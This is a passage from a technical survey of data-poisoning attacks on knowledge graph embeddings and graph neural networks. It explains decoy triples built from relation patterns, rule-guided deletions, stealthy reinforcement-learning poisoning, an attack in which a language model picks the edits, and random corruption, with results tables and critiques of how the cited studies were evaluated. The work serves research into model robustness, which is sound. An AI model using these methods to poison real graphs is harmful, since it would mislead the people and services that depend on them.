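‖Cara + citizenOf − France‖ = ‖France + hasCitizen − Cara‖

If training fits (Cara, citizenOf, France), it fits (France, hasCitizen, Cara) equally well, although the graph does not contain that triple. For composition, suppose that bornIn + locatedIn = citizenOf. Then

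‖Ana + citizenOf − France‖ ≤ ‖Ana + bornIn − Lyon‖ + ‖Lyon + locatedIn − France‖

If both conditions fit well, the conclusion cannot fit badly.

How useful symmetry is to an attacker depends more on the model. In TransE, Ana + marriedTo = Ben and Ben + marriedTo = Ana can both hold only if marriedTo is the zero vector. DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so it treats every relation as symmetric, even citizenOf. An exact reasoner would treat citizenOf as symmetric only if someone had given it a rule saying so.

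### Promoting a decoy

Link prediction ranks candidates against each other, so an attacker can demote a true answer by promoting a false one. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) call the false triple a decoy. In their example, a bank's model links Karl to a mobster, and the attacker adds triples that connect Karl to the unsuspicious Bob.

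Adding the decoy itself would achieve nothing in their tests, because the filtered protocol removes known triples from the ranking. The attacker instead adds triples from which the decoy would follow. If the target is (Ana, citizenOf, France) and the decoy is (Ana, citizenOf, Japan), the additions are:

- for symmetry, (Japan, citizenOf, Ana)
- for inversion, (Japan, hasCitizen, Ana)
- for composition, (Ana, bornIn, Osaka) and (Osaka, locatedIn, Japan)

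For symmetry, the attacker reuses the target triple's relation, citizenOf. For inversion, the attacker searches the victim model's relation vectors for the one that comes closest to cancelling citizenOf, so that the two sum to nearly zero in TransE or multiply to nearly one in multiplicative models. For composition, the attacker combines the vectors of every pair of relations and keeps the pair whose result is closest to citizenOf.

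The next choice is the decoy entity, for which Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three methods. One takes the false answer ranked just below the target, since the two scores are probably close. Another takes the entity whose vector is least similar to the true answer's. The third looks for a case in which the model's own scores violate the pattern. It converts scores into values between 0 and 1 and computes

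truth of the rule = b · d − b + 1

where b is the value of the triple to be added and d that of the decoy. With b = 0.9 and d = 0.1 the result is 0.19, and with both at 0.1 it is 0.91. The attacker takes the lowest result, which belongs to a decoy that scores badly although its supporting triple scores well. (For DistMult under symmetry, b and d are always equal, so the formula merely selects the decoy whose value is nearest 0.5.) Composition also needs a middle entity, such as Osaka, and the attacker chooses the one that gives the formula its highest value.

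Splitting the choice into these steps avoids searching millions of possible additions. On WN18, choosing triples by symmetry took 20 to 35 seconds per model, compared with 82 to 667 seconds for Zhang and colleagues' direct addition method.

In the experiments, a white-box attacker gets one decoy for the target's head and one for its tail. The attacker therefore adds two triples per target for symmetry and inversion, and four for composition. The targets are all the test triples that the victim model ranked in its top ten. There are between 1,195 and 1,369 per model on WN18RR, and between 3,342 and 5,359 on FB15k-237. The table gives the targets' MRR after retraining, using the best decoy method in each case. The earlier attacks are direct addition and CRIAGE.

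| Graph and model | Clean | Best earlier attack | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
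| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their attacks beat the earlier ones in every case, but two of the eight comparisons are ties at two decimal places. The advantage is large only for the three multiplicative models on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, random additions anywhere in the graph lowered ComplEx's score to 0.55, so exploiting symmetry accounts for only about 0.04 of its fall.

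Decoys push the true answer out of first place, but usually not far down the ranking. The symmetry attack lowered ConvE's Hits@1 on WN18RR from 0.89 to 0.28, but its MRR only to 0.61. If 28% of the answers had stayed first and all the others had dropped to second, the MRR would have been 0.64, so most displaced answers cannot have fallen far. A system that uses only the top answer would be misled, but someone reading the top ten would usually still see the true answer.

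Symmetry worked most widely, partly because DistMult gives (Japan, citizenOf, Ana) and the decoy the same score by construction. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that ComplEx and ConvE also score reversed triples alike. Inversion was also at a disadvantage because it needs inverse relations, which the makers of both benchmarks had removed. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the attacks on WN18, which still has inverse relations, inversion became the best attack on ComplEx, lowering its MRR from 0.99 to 0.84, against 0.89 for symmetry. Symmetry was still the best attack on the other three models.

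Symmetry works differently on TransE. The added triple pulls Ana's vector towards Japan + citizenOf. Ana + citizenOf then lands two steps of citizenOf away from Japan, so the decoy's score improves little, but Ana's vector has moved away from the position that fits the true answer. The result depends on the choice of decoy. When Bhardwaj and colleagues chose decoys with the truth formula, symmetry raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.57.

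Composition also improved TransE on WN18RR, to at least 0.53, and the decoys' ranks improved too. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the dataset contains no compositions and that adding some taught the model a pattern that helped with every triple. They also caution against using an attack's strength to measure how far a model relies on a pattern, because nobody has measured how often each pattern occurs in the benchmarks.

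### Deleting the triple that explains a prediction

The decoy attack still reads the victim's vectors. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, work from the training triples alone. They run the rule learner AnyBURL on the graph for 100 seconds and restrict it to three short forms:

- r(X, Y) → h(X, Y)
- r₁(X, Z) ∧ r₂(Z, Y) → h(X, Y)
- r(X, b) → h(X, a)

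The variables can swap places, so the first form includes symmetry and inversion. The second form is composition. The third applies to particular entities a and b, as in the learned rule that cheese contains whatever nutrients milk contains.

The attacker then uses abduction, which starts from a conclusion and looks for an explanation, here a set of triples that would yield the conclusion when combined with the rules. Finding the best explanation is intractable in general, so Betz and colleagues consider only derivations that apply a single rule once, and choose the one whose rule has the highest confidence. This takes about 0.05 seconds per target.

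One of their targets in FB15k-237 is the Japanese nationality of the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro. The most confident applicable rule, at 0.76, infers nationality from the country of a person's birthplace, and the explanation consists of two triples:

- (Sawashiro, born, Tokyo)
- (Tokyo, located, Japan)

The attacker deletes one of these triples at random. To add a triple instead, the attacker copies the chosen one, keeps the entity it shares with the target, and replaces the other entity with a random one that has no triples of that kind. Copying (Tokyo, located, Japan) this way might produce a triple with a film or a profession in place of Tokyo.

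While testing this attack, Betz and colleagues found a flaw in how Bhardwaj and colleagues had evaluated their instance attribution attacks. After each attack, the evaluation removed the deleted triples and all non-target test triples from the filter, so other true answers counted as mistakes when they outranked the target. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, changing the filter this way lowered the MRR from 1.00 to 0.76 without any change to the model, and a real attack lowered it to 0.62. Almost two thirds of the apparent damage therefore came from the scoring. The flaw also helps explain why random deletions on FB15k-237 seemed so harmful in the previous section, where retraining was the suspected cause.

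Betz and colleagues kept the filter fixed, averaged five runs and added a baseline that retrains the model on unchanged data. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 100 targets after one edit per target. All the targets ranked first before the attack. Each white-box figure is the result of the best of seven methods.

| Graph and model | Retraining only | Random deletion | White-box deletion | Rule-based deletion | White-box addition | Rule-based addition |
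|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

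The rule-based deletions match the best white-box deletions to within 0.01 MRR in every case, and the rule-based additions are slightly stronger on WN18RR. Across MRR and Hits@1, the rule-based attack came first or second in 17 of 24 comparisons. All the methods were mostly ineffective on FB15k-237. The best deletions lowered MRR by only about 0.04 or 0.05 more than retraining alone, and for ConvE even a random addition (0.79) was slightly more effective than the rule-based one.

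The rules also show how the two graphs differ. In WN18RR, a symmetry rule with confidence 0.92 derives a typical target from its reverse triple. In the other graph, other rules also derive Sawashiro's nationality from triples recording that she is a Japanese voice actor and lives in Tokyo.

### Do embeddings behave like rules?

Betz and colleagues conclude that symbolic methods can partly explain embeddings after the fact. A successful deletion shows only that the triple was influential, not that the embedding has in some sense learned the rules. On WN18RR, cosine similarity, gradients, rules and language models all tend to pick the reverse triple, so the success of any one of them is weak evidence of how the model reaches its answer.

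More direct evidence comes from the thesis of Betz (2025), *Symbolic Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*. One test query on the benchmark graph Codex-M asks for an employer of the physicist Michael Fisher, and the answer is King's College. Two short rules predict this answer, each with a confidence of about 0.08. One uses the triple stating that Fisher studied there, and the other uses the triple stating that Leiden University employed him. Betz removed these triples and retrained two embedding models, ComplEx and HittER* (a transformer model), six times for each setting. The table shows the average rank of King's College.

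| Triples removed | ComplEx | HittER* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Studied at King's College | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Worked at Leiden | 31 | 44 |
| Both | 68 | 97 |

The triples found using the rules were the right ones, but the embeddings combined them differently than AnyBURL does. AnyBURL's standard method scores an answer by its single most confident rule. It ranked King's College tenth, and removing either triple alone didn't change that rank, because the rule that used the other triple had about the same confidence. Both embeddings seem to add the two pieces of evidence together, and they depend far more on the Leiden triple, although the two rules have almost equal confidence. These results come from one query, and the ranks varied widely between runs.

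Betz also tested whether embeddings find correct answers that rules miss. For each test query, the rules were used to generate up to 100 candidates, and an embedding ranked only those. If the embeddings had relied on patterns the rules don't capture, this restriction would have removed some of their correct answers and lowered their MRR. MRR did not fall in any of 24 combinations of model and graph, and mostly rose slightly. This is good evidence that the rules cover what the embeddings find, but weaker evidence that the two work alike, because AnyBURL had learned about five million rules from the 272,115 triples of FB15k-237, and an answer needed the support of only one of them.

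The rules and ComplEx disagree on other queries. For a query about what contains the city of Darwin, the rules ranked Australia first with a score of 0.66, while the next candidate scored 0.03. One rule supports this answer by transitivity, because Australia contains the Northern Territory, which contains Darwin. ComplEx ranked Australia seventh, behind six Australian states, perhaps because their vectors resemble that of the Northern Territory. Betz found this case by searching for large disagreements, so it doesn't show how common they are.

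The decoy attack tests whether embeddings follow a rule more directly than deletion does, because it adds triples that meet the rule's conditions and checks whether the model then rates the conclusion as more plausible. Symmetry decoys had this effect on the multiplicative models, while composition decoys had little effect on their targets. Together with the Darwin example, this suggests that embeddings follow some one-step patterns closely and chains of triples less reliably. However, the composition attack may have had little effect because it picked unsuitable relations. Attackers don't need to know how closely embeddings follow the rules, because they only need the rules to locate the triple. Zhao and colleagues later used learned rules in the same way for an untargeted attack.

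### Keeping the additions plausible

A triple such as (Japan, citizenOf, Ana) may fool DistMult, but a person checking the graph would notice it. In *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021) therefore measure the damage and also limit the risk of discovery. They assume that a moderator screens new triples with the embedding model itself, so the risk of adding a triple is one minus its plausibility. The attacker must keep either the total risk or the risk of the riskiest triple within a set limit.

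Their attacker, called RATA, is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. It adds triples one at a time until the budget or a limit of 50 additions runs out. Choosing a whole triple at once would mean comparing every combination of head, relation and tail, so three neural networks choose them in turn. The reward comes only at the end:

reward = (1 − 1/T + ε) · (fall in the target's score)

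T is the length of the sequence and ε is a small constant. Longer sequences receive a higher reward, which encourages the agent to spread its budget over many low-risk additions.

Banerjee and colleagues call the attack black-box because the agent receives only scores and risks, but the attack still needs a great deal of access. Measuring the fall in the target's score requires training on the poisoned graph, and the agent learns from 100 such sequences per target by default. An attacker who could not reproduce the victim's training would have to wait for the victim to retrain each time.

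The experiments used FB15k and WN18, with 100 targets drawn from the 500 test triples that the model scored highest. Banerjee and colleagues first ran the earlier attacks without a limit and measured their risk, then limited RATA to a percentage of that risk. For DistMult on WN18, direct addition lowered the MRR from 0.47 to 0.34, and CRIAGE lowered it to 0.27. RATA lowered it to 0.37 with 70% of the risk, 0.32 with 80% and 0.28 with all of it. Across the models and graphs, RATA roughly matched direct addition with 80% of the risk, a modest saving, but never quite matched CRIAGE on DistMult. The comparison holds risk equal but not the number of triples, which RATA's reward encourages it to increase.

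The risk measure is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. DistMult, for instance, gives (Japan, citizenOf, Ana) and (Ana, citizenOf, Japan) the same score, so a moderator who relied on it could not tell them apart.

MaSS, a black-box attack from 2023, uses composition to promote a chosen false fact, whereas RATA demotes a true one. MaSS adds a path of triples between two entities so that the retrained model predicts a false link between them. To stay stealthy, it uses triples that are individually plausible and leaves the model's other predictions largely intact.

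### Letting a language model choose

LLMAtKGE, the multiple-choice attack by Li and colleagues described earlier, replaces the rule learner with a large language model that generates plain-English reasons for its choices. The method needs no labelled examples of successful attacks, which would take a lot of computation to collect because each requires retraining a victim model.

The candidate triples need filtering first, because an entity in FB15k-237 can have more neighbouring triples than fit in the prompt. Long lists also make the model switch between candidates. In one recorded case, it alternated between the reverse of the target and a candidate it treated as identical to the target, and wrote that it was "really confused".

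For deletions, a second language model converts the target and its neighbouring triples into vectors and keeps the neighbours most similar to the target, typically between 3 and 30. Li and colleagues fine-tune this filter by training it to classify triples as true or false. They also give it a summary of each entity's surroundings several links away, computed from TransE vectors, so that it does not rely on wording alone. This tuning took about three hours for WN18RR and eight for FB15k-237, whereas AnyBURL ran for 100 seconds in the work of Betz and colleagues.

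To add a triple, the attacker takes an influential triple and replaces one of its entities. The candidate replacements are the entities two or three links from the target that score highest on three measures of how central a node is in the graph.

The prompt has up to four parts: an instruction, a worked example, the options, and descriptions of the entities. The attack uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better. The table shows the targets' MRR after one edit per target. The figure in brackets is the better result of two other black-box attacks, the rule-based one and PLM-Attack.

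| Edit and graph | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, WN18RR | 0.21 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.31) | 0.14 (0.20) | 0.66 (0.54) |
| Deletion, FB15k-237 | 0.65 (0.57) | 0.63 (0.60) | 0.53 (0.56) | 0.64 (0.66) |
| Addition, WN18RR | 0.92 (0.86) | 0.91 (0.82) | 0.87 (0.88) | 0.81 (0.81) |
| Addition, FB15k-237 | 0.67 (0.65) | 0.68 (0.66) | 0.61 (0.63) | 0.65 (0.74) |

LLMAtKGE did best in 8 of the 16 cases and tied in one. It improved most clearly on other attacks when deleting triples from WN18RR against the three multiplicative models. Rules are still better for additions to WN18RR against DistMult and ComplEx, and for deletions against TransE. On FB15k-237, LLMAtKGE did about as well against DistMult as random edits (0.66 for both deletion and addition). Random deletions there left the four models with scores between 0.62 and 0.76, well below the 0.82 to 0.87 that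 Betz and colleagues measured with a fixed filter. This suggests that the older scoring still overstates the damage in these figures.

Li and colleagues also tested deletions on WN18RR with parts of the prompt removed. For DistMult, the MRR was 0.24 with neither the example nor the descriptions, 0.21 with the example alone and 0.32 with the descriptions alone. The example contains a strong hint. Its target triple puts "telephone" and "call" in the same group of verbs, and the reverse triple is identified in the explanation as the one to delete, although the printed template then gives the number of a different option as the answer. The attack still beats the rules without the example, so the hint accounts for only part of its success.

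The length of the list also matters. On FB15k-237, deletions chosen from only five options left DistMult at 0.70, a weaker attack than random deletion, while ten options brought it to 0.65. Li and colleagues attribute the better results on WN18RR partly to the language model's training, which probably covered the meanings of ordinary English words. The model would not have this advantage on a company's private graph full of internal codes, which they did not test.

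Li and colleagues claim written explanations as their main advantage over earlier attacks, but support them only with case studies. In the "feverish" example, one of the model's explanations for rejecting the other options is mistaken. It treats a triple stating that pyrexia is a kind of symptom as stating the opposite, and labels it incorrect. For the addition, the model replaces "pyrexia" with "unfitness", on the grounds that a noun whose adjective is "unfit" should disturb the learned link to "feverish". Retraining can measure whether such an edit lowers a target's rank, but a lower rank would not confirm the model's explanation.

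## How much overall damage do small corruptions of triples or embeddings do?

Most of the attacks described so far start from a chosen fact. The simplest untargeted attack is random corruption. In *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks*, Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied it separately to the graph, the learned vectors and the training labels. The results below come from the paper's 2024 preprint.

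### Graph, vectors and labels

Kapoor and colleagues trained five models (DistMult, ComplEx and the newer QMult, MuRE and Keci) on five graphs. Besides FB15k-237 and WN18RR, they used KINSHIP, which records family ties among 104 people; UMLS, which covers 135 medical concepts; and NELL-995-h100, which contains automatically extracted facts. They corrupted each batch of training examples separately, so a triple that was false in one pass through the data could be intact in the next, which is milder than a permanent edit to the graph.

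| What the attacker corrupts | Access needed | Share at which MRR clearly falls |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | Permission to edit the graph | 32% on most graphs, 8% for some models on FB15k-237, hardly at all on NELL-995-h100 |
| Vectors | Write access to the model | 16% on all graphs, 1% or 2% on KINSHIP and UMLS |
| Labels | Control of the training program | 0.1% on the three larger graphs, where MRR drops almost to zero |

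The percentages don't measure the same thing, although they make the labels look by far the most fragile. In this kind of training, each example is a head and a relation, such as (Ana, bornIn, ?), and its label vector has one entry for every entity in the graph, with 1 for recorded answers and 0 for all others. Kapoor and colleagues invert the whole vector. On WN18RR, inverting a single vector labels some 40,000 false triples as true, nearly half as many as the training set contains. Inverting 0.1% of the vectors adds 3.5 million false triples on WN18RR, 40 times the size of its training set, and 3.9 million on FB15k-237, 14 times the size of its training set. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that label flipping in this form does not suit embeddings.

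A small amount of graph corruption sometimes raised MRR. This happened for DistMult on UMLS and for every model except MuRE on NELL-995-h100, perhaps because the false triples kept the models from overfitting the training data.

### Disturbing the vectors of a trained model

A direct change to a trained model's vectors takes effect immediately and leaves no trace in the graph. Vectors can also change without an attacker, through quantisation (storing numbers less precisely to save space), noise added for privacy, or continual updates (Bio-Ontology Research Group, *New publication at ESWC 2026*, 2026).

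To measure the effect, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, added random noise to the entity vectors:

disturbed vector = e + α · ε

Here e is the entity's vector, ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and α sets the strength of the noise. The spread of the distribution is σ, and 99.73% of the numbers in the vectors have an absolute value of at most σ. The table shows the MRR of five of their models on FB15k-237.

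| Model | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.262 | 0.133 |
| RotatE | 0.286 | 0.161 |
| DistMult | 0.282 | 0.189 |
| ComplEx | 0.281 | 0.161 |
| ConvE | 0.174 | 0.050 |

Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained the same five models on this graph with their own code and got undisturbed MRRs between 0.288 (RotatE) and 0.324 (ConvE). Compared with these rough baselines, α = 2 lowers ConvE's MRR by almost half and RotatE's hardly at all.

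If σ is a standard deviation, noise at α = 2 is typically larger than almost every number it disturbs, although Song and colleagues call such noise minor. The models may tolerate it because random errors in many positions partly cancel when the scoring function adds them up. In a space of d dimensions, a random step has about 1/√d of its length in any given direction, which is a twentieth for vectors of 400 numbers. An attacker who could read the vectors could put the whole step into the direction that most harms a chosen answer. Tests with random noise therefore measure how well a model tolerates accidental errors, and probably understate the damage an attacker with the same access could do.

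### Choosing triples by their scores

Most attackers can only edit the graph, and editing some triples may do more damage than editing others. In 2026, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues tested whether plausibility scores reveal which ones in *When Confidence Turns Against You*. The attack targets a prediction service that scores any triple submitted to it and periodically retrains on an open graph. The attacker looks up the scores, edits some triples and waits for the service to retrain.

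The experiments simulate this as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model and score every training triple with it.
2. Sort the triples by score and divide them into ten equal groups, from Q1 (lowest) to Q10 (highest).
3. From one group, draw triples at random until they make up 2%, 4% or 6% of the training set.
4. In each, replace the head, the relation or the tail with a random one.
5. Train a new model on the changed graph and measure its MRR on unchanged test triples.

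The baseline makes the same replacements but draws from the whole training set. Even a 2% budget on FB15k-237 is 5,442 triples, whereas the targeted attacks in earlier sections made a handful of edits per fact. At 6%, the attacker corrupts more than half of the chosen group.

Memariani and colleagues tested eight models (the earlier five plus TransH, RotatE and DualE) on the five graphs above. They ran every setting with six random seeds and report 9,792 runs in total, but the design as described accounts for only 8,160. A sixth graph would bring it to exactly 9,792. The table shows the percentage fall in MRR, averaged over the eight models. "Worst group" is the group that did the most damage to each model.

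| Graph | Triples per entity | Random, 2% | Worst group, 2% | Random, 6% | Worst group, 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 103 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| UMLS | 48 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| FB15k-237 | 21 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| WN18RR | 2.3 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 19.4 |

Across all graphs and models, corrupting 2%, 4% and 6% of the triples at random lowered MRR by 3.3%, 6.8% and 9.9%. Corrupting the worst groups instead lowered it by 7.0%, 10.3% and 13.9%. Targeting the worst group therefore added about as much damage as corrupting another 2% of the graph at random. At 6% corruption, an MRR of 0.30 would fall to about 0.27 with random corruption and about 0.26 with the worst group.

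DualE on WN18RR lost a far larger share of its MRR than any other combination of model and graph. With 6% of the triples corrupted, it lost 44.5% to the worst group and 30.9% to random corruption. The losses were 37.7% and 1.3% at 2%, and 32.4% and 18.2% at 4%. The worst group did less damage at 4% than at 2%, which suggests that some of the loss comes from unstable training. No other model on that graph lost more than 26%.

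In 5 of the 120 combinations of graph, model and budget, random corruption did more harm than every one of the ten groups:

| Graph and model | Budget | Random | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS, RotatE | 4% | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| UMLS, RotatE | 6% | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| FB15k-237, Keci | 4% | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| NELL-995-h100, MuRE | 6% | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| WN18RR, QMult | 2% | 1.4 | 0.5 |

These cases are odd because a random draw takes about a tenth of its triples from each group. If the damage from individual triples added up, random corruption would do about as much harm as corrupting the average group, and it could do more harm than the worst group only by chance. Most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But RotatE on UMLS lost more to random corruption than to the worst group at two budgets, so for that pair, errors scattered across the graph may be worse than the same number concentrated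 among triples with similar scores.

### Why a plausible triple may not matter

In the three denser graphs, the most damaging triples usually had medium to high scores, and groups Q7 to Q9 often did more harm than Q10. In the two sparse graphs, larger losses often came from groups in the lower half of the score range.

A triple's score measures how well it fits the trained model. Its influence is how much the model's rankings change when someone replaces it, which depends on what other triples support the same vectors. Memariani and colleagues argue that a model trained on a dense graph barely uses the lowest-scoring triples, because it never learned them well. The highest-scoring triples fit well partly because many other triples support the same vectors, and those remain after the attack. The model has also learned the triples with intermediate scores, but they have less support from other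 triples. In a sparse graph, a low-scoring triple may be one of only two or three about an entity, so the entity's vector depends on it even if it fits badly.

The averaging calculation for TransE leads to a similar conclusion, because in it how far an entity moves depends on the share of its triples that are false. If an attacker corrupts 6% of all triples at random, an entity with 100 triples will have about six false ones and move slightly. Of the entities with two triples, about 88% will keep both and not move, while most of the rest will have one false triple and move far. An attacker therefore gains more from choosing the right triples when the graph is sparse.

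Density does not fully explain the differences between graphs, since UMLS has more than twice as many triples per entity as FB15k-237 but lost twice as much MRR to random corruption at 6%. The five graphs also differ in size, subject and number of relations, so an effect of density is plausible but untested. Memariani and colleagues say that testing it would take a separate analysis of each graph's structure.

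The ranking itself may also distort the pattern. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, point out that scores for different relations follow different distributions, so a high score for one relation may be an ordinary one for another. Sorting all triples by raw score therefore partly sorts them by relation. In this second study, they instead compare each triple with its own competitors:

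margin(h, r, t) = score(h, r, t) − b(h, r)

The boundary b(h, r) is set so that 99% of the entities not recorded as answers to (h, r, ?) score at or below it. A positive margin means that Lyon, for example, outscores nearly every other candidate for Ana's birthplace. Across seven graphs and six models, the triples whose deletion did the most damage usually had margins in the middle of the distribution, which supports the idea that influential triples are neither the best nor the worst learned. It is less clear that sparse graphs are an exception once the scores are comparable.

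Replacing a triple removes a true triple and adds a false one, and *Mind The Margins* also tests these two changes separately. When triples equal to 6% of the training set were deleted, the most harmful selection lowered MRR by 12.4% on average, while the most harmful additions of the same number lowered it by 5.2%. Most of the damage from replacements probably comes from losing true triples. Deletions also did more damage than additions in the targeted attacks. Some additions improved performance. For ComplEx on WN18RR, adding one selection equal to 2% of the training set raised MRR by 15.1%. The largest gains usually came from triples that the model already ranked highly, some of which may have been true facts missing from the graph.

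### The worst of ten against a single baseline

The figures for the score-based attack have a built-in advantage. For each graph, model and budget, Memariani and colleagues measured the damage from all ten groups on the test triples and then reported the largest:

reported damage = max over Q1, …, Q10 of the average fall in test MRR

The random baseline used only one strategy, so its result could not be picked from several. Even if all ten groups were equally harmful, measurement error would make one of them appear the most harmful. With normally distributed errors, the largest of ten measurements exceeds the true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

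How much this matters depends on how far MRR varies between training runs. For most combinations of model and graph, Méroué and colleagues found a standard deviation across five seeds of 0.001 to 0.003, at most about 1% of the MRR. Averaged over six runs, errors of that size would give the worst of ten groups an advantage of roughly 0.6 percentage points, compared with an average gap of about 4 points. RotatE on WN18RR varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.039 on an MRR of 0.326. That would give the worst group an advantage of about 7.5 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points by which Memariani and colleagues' attack beat random corruption there at 6%. These estimates are rough because the two teams trained their models separately and the random choice of triples adds its own variation. They suggest that the groups do differ, but by less than reported, and that for unstable models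 the difference could be mostly chance.

Memariani and colleagues also compared each group with the baseline using paired t-tests, with a significance threshold of 0.05 and no stated correction for the number of tests. Ten groups in 120 settings make 1,200 comparisons, of which about 30 would show significant extra harm by chance if the tests are two-sided. The distribution of the significant results is better evidence, because in the dense graphs they cluster in the upper groups, whereas chance results would be scattered.

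The same caution applies more strongly to *Mind The Margins*, which reports the strongest of six selections, one of them random, and bases each result on a single training run. Deleting 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of FB15k-237 lowered Keci's MRR by 10.1%, 7.8%, 23.7%, 12.3% and 60.9%, respectively. These drops are too erratic to be explained by the share deleted alone.

A fair comparison would require the attacker to choose the group without seeing the test results, either by using separate validation triples or by following a rule developed on other graphs, such as "use Q8 if the graph is dense". The damage from corrupting that group would then be compared with the damage from random corruption in new training runs. Alternatively, the baseline could be the worst result from ten random draws. A real attacker would also have to choose without test results, because finding the worst group by trial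 would mean poisoning the graph ten times and waiting for the victim to retrain after each attempt.

The random baseline must also change the same number of triples, as it does in both of these studies. *HeRE* (2026), a study of automatically extracted Hebrew facts, shows how a comparison without this control can make a useful filter look like a failure. Filtering out doubtful triples cut the training graph by 43% and lowered MRR from 0.161 to 0.093, but a random selection of the same size scored only 0.075. The filter had therefore kept the more useful triples, and MRR fell because the graph had fewer triples overall.

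Random corruption is also a weak baseline. If influence depends on how many other triples support an entity, an attacker might do just as well by counting each entity's triples, which requires no model scores. Memariani and colleagues left out another obvious comparison, the rule-based untargeted attack by Zhao and colleagues, because its code was not public and it needs an extra rule-learning stage. Their results therefore don't establish whether access to a model's scores gives an attacker any advantage over using the graph alone.

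## What carries over from attacks on graph neural networks?

Researchers attacking knowledge graph embeddings borrowed several methods from attacks on graph neural networks, which began in 2018, a year before the first attacks on embeddings. Poisoning the triples behind an embedding has no effect until the victim retrains, but an attack on a graph neural network can work without retraining, because the network computes each node's vector from its neighbours' vectors whenever it makes a prediction.

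### How a false edge spreads

Graph neural networks compute by message passing, in which every node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours at each layer. Suppose three nodes, Ana, Lyon and Japan, are described by the single numbers 1, 3 and 8. The only edge joins Ana and Lyon, and each layer replaces a node's number with the average of that number and its neighbours' numbers. An attacker then adds the false triple (Lyon, locatedIn, Japan).

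| | Ana | Lyon | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| True graph, layer 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| True graph, layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| With the false edge, layer 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| With the false edge, layer 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The false edge changes Lyon's number at the first layer, from 2 to 4. Ana has no edge to Japan, so her number changes only at the second layer, when she receives Lyon's altered number. If Lyon had ten more neighbours, all with the number 2, the false edge would raise its number only to 2.5. A high degree (number of edges) therefore protects a node, much as having many true triples limits how far a false one can move an entity's vector in TransE.

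The average treats all edges alike. R-GCN, the relational graph convolutional network, has separate weights for each relation. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Blackknife*, write its update as

hᵢ′ = σ(W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ Wᵣhⱼ / cᵢ,ᵣ)

where j runs over the neighbours that relation r connects to node i, Wᵣ holds the weights for that relation and W₀ those for the node itself. The constant cᵢ,ᵣ is usually the number of such neighbours, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Take single numbers again, with W₀ = 0.5, a weight of 0.5 for bornIn and 0.1 for locatedIn, and ignore σ. Lyon's number is 0.5 · 3 + 0.5 · 1 = 2, and the false locatedIn edge to Japan raises it to 2.8. Had the attacker used a relation with a weight of 0.5, it would have risen to 6. An attacker on a relational network must therefore choose the relation as carefully as the neighbour.

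A scoring function such as DistMult can use these vectors for link prediction. If the system recomputes the vectors for each query, a false triple takes effect immediately, as it does in an exact reasoner. If the system stores them, the triple has no effect until it next updates them.

### Three attacks from 2018 and 2019

The first attacks were on models that classify nodes in graphs with one kind of edge, for example by predicting a paper's research field from its words and citations. The model was usually a graph convolutional network (GCN), whose layers average information from neighbouring nodes, much as in the first example.

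In 2018, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann introduced Nettack, which tries to change the predicted class of one chosen node. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN without the nonlinear functions between its layers, so that two layers reduce to

class scores = Â² X W

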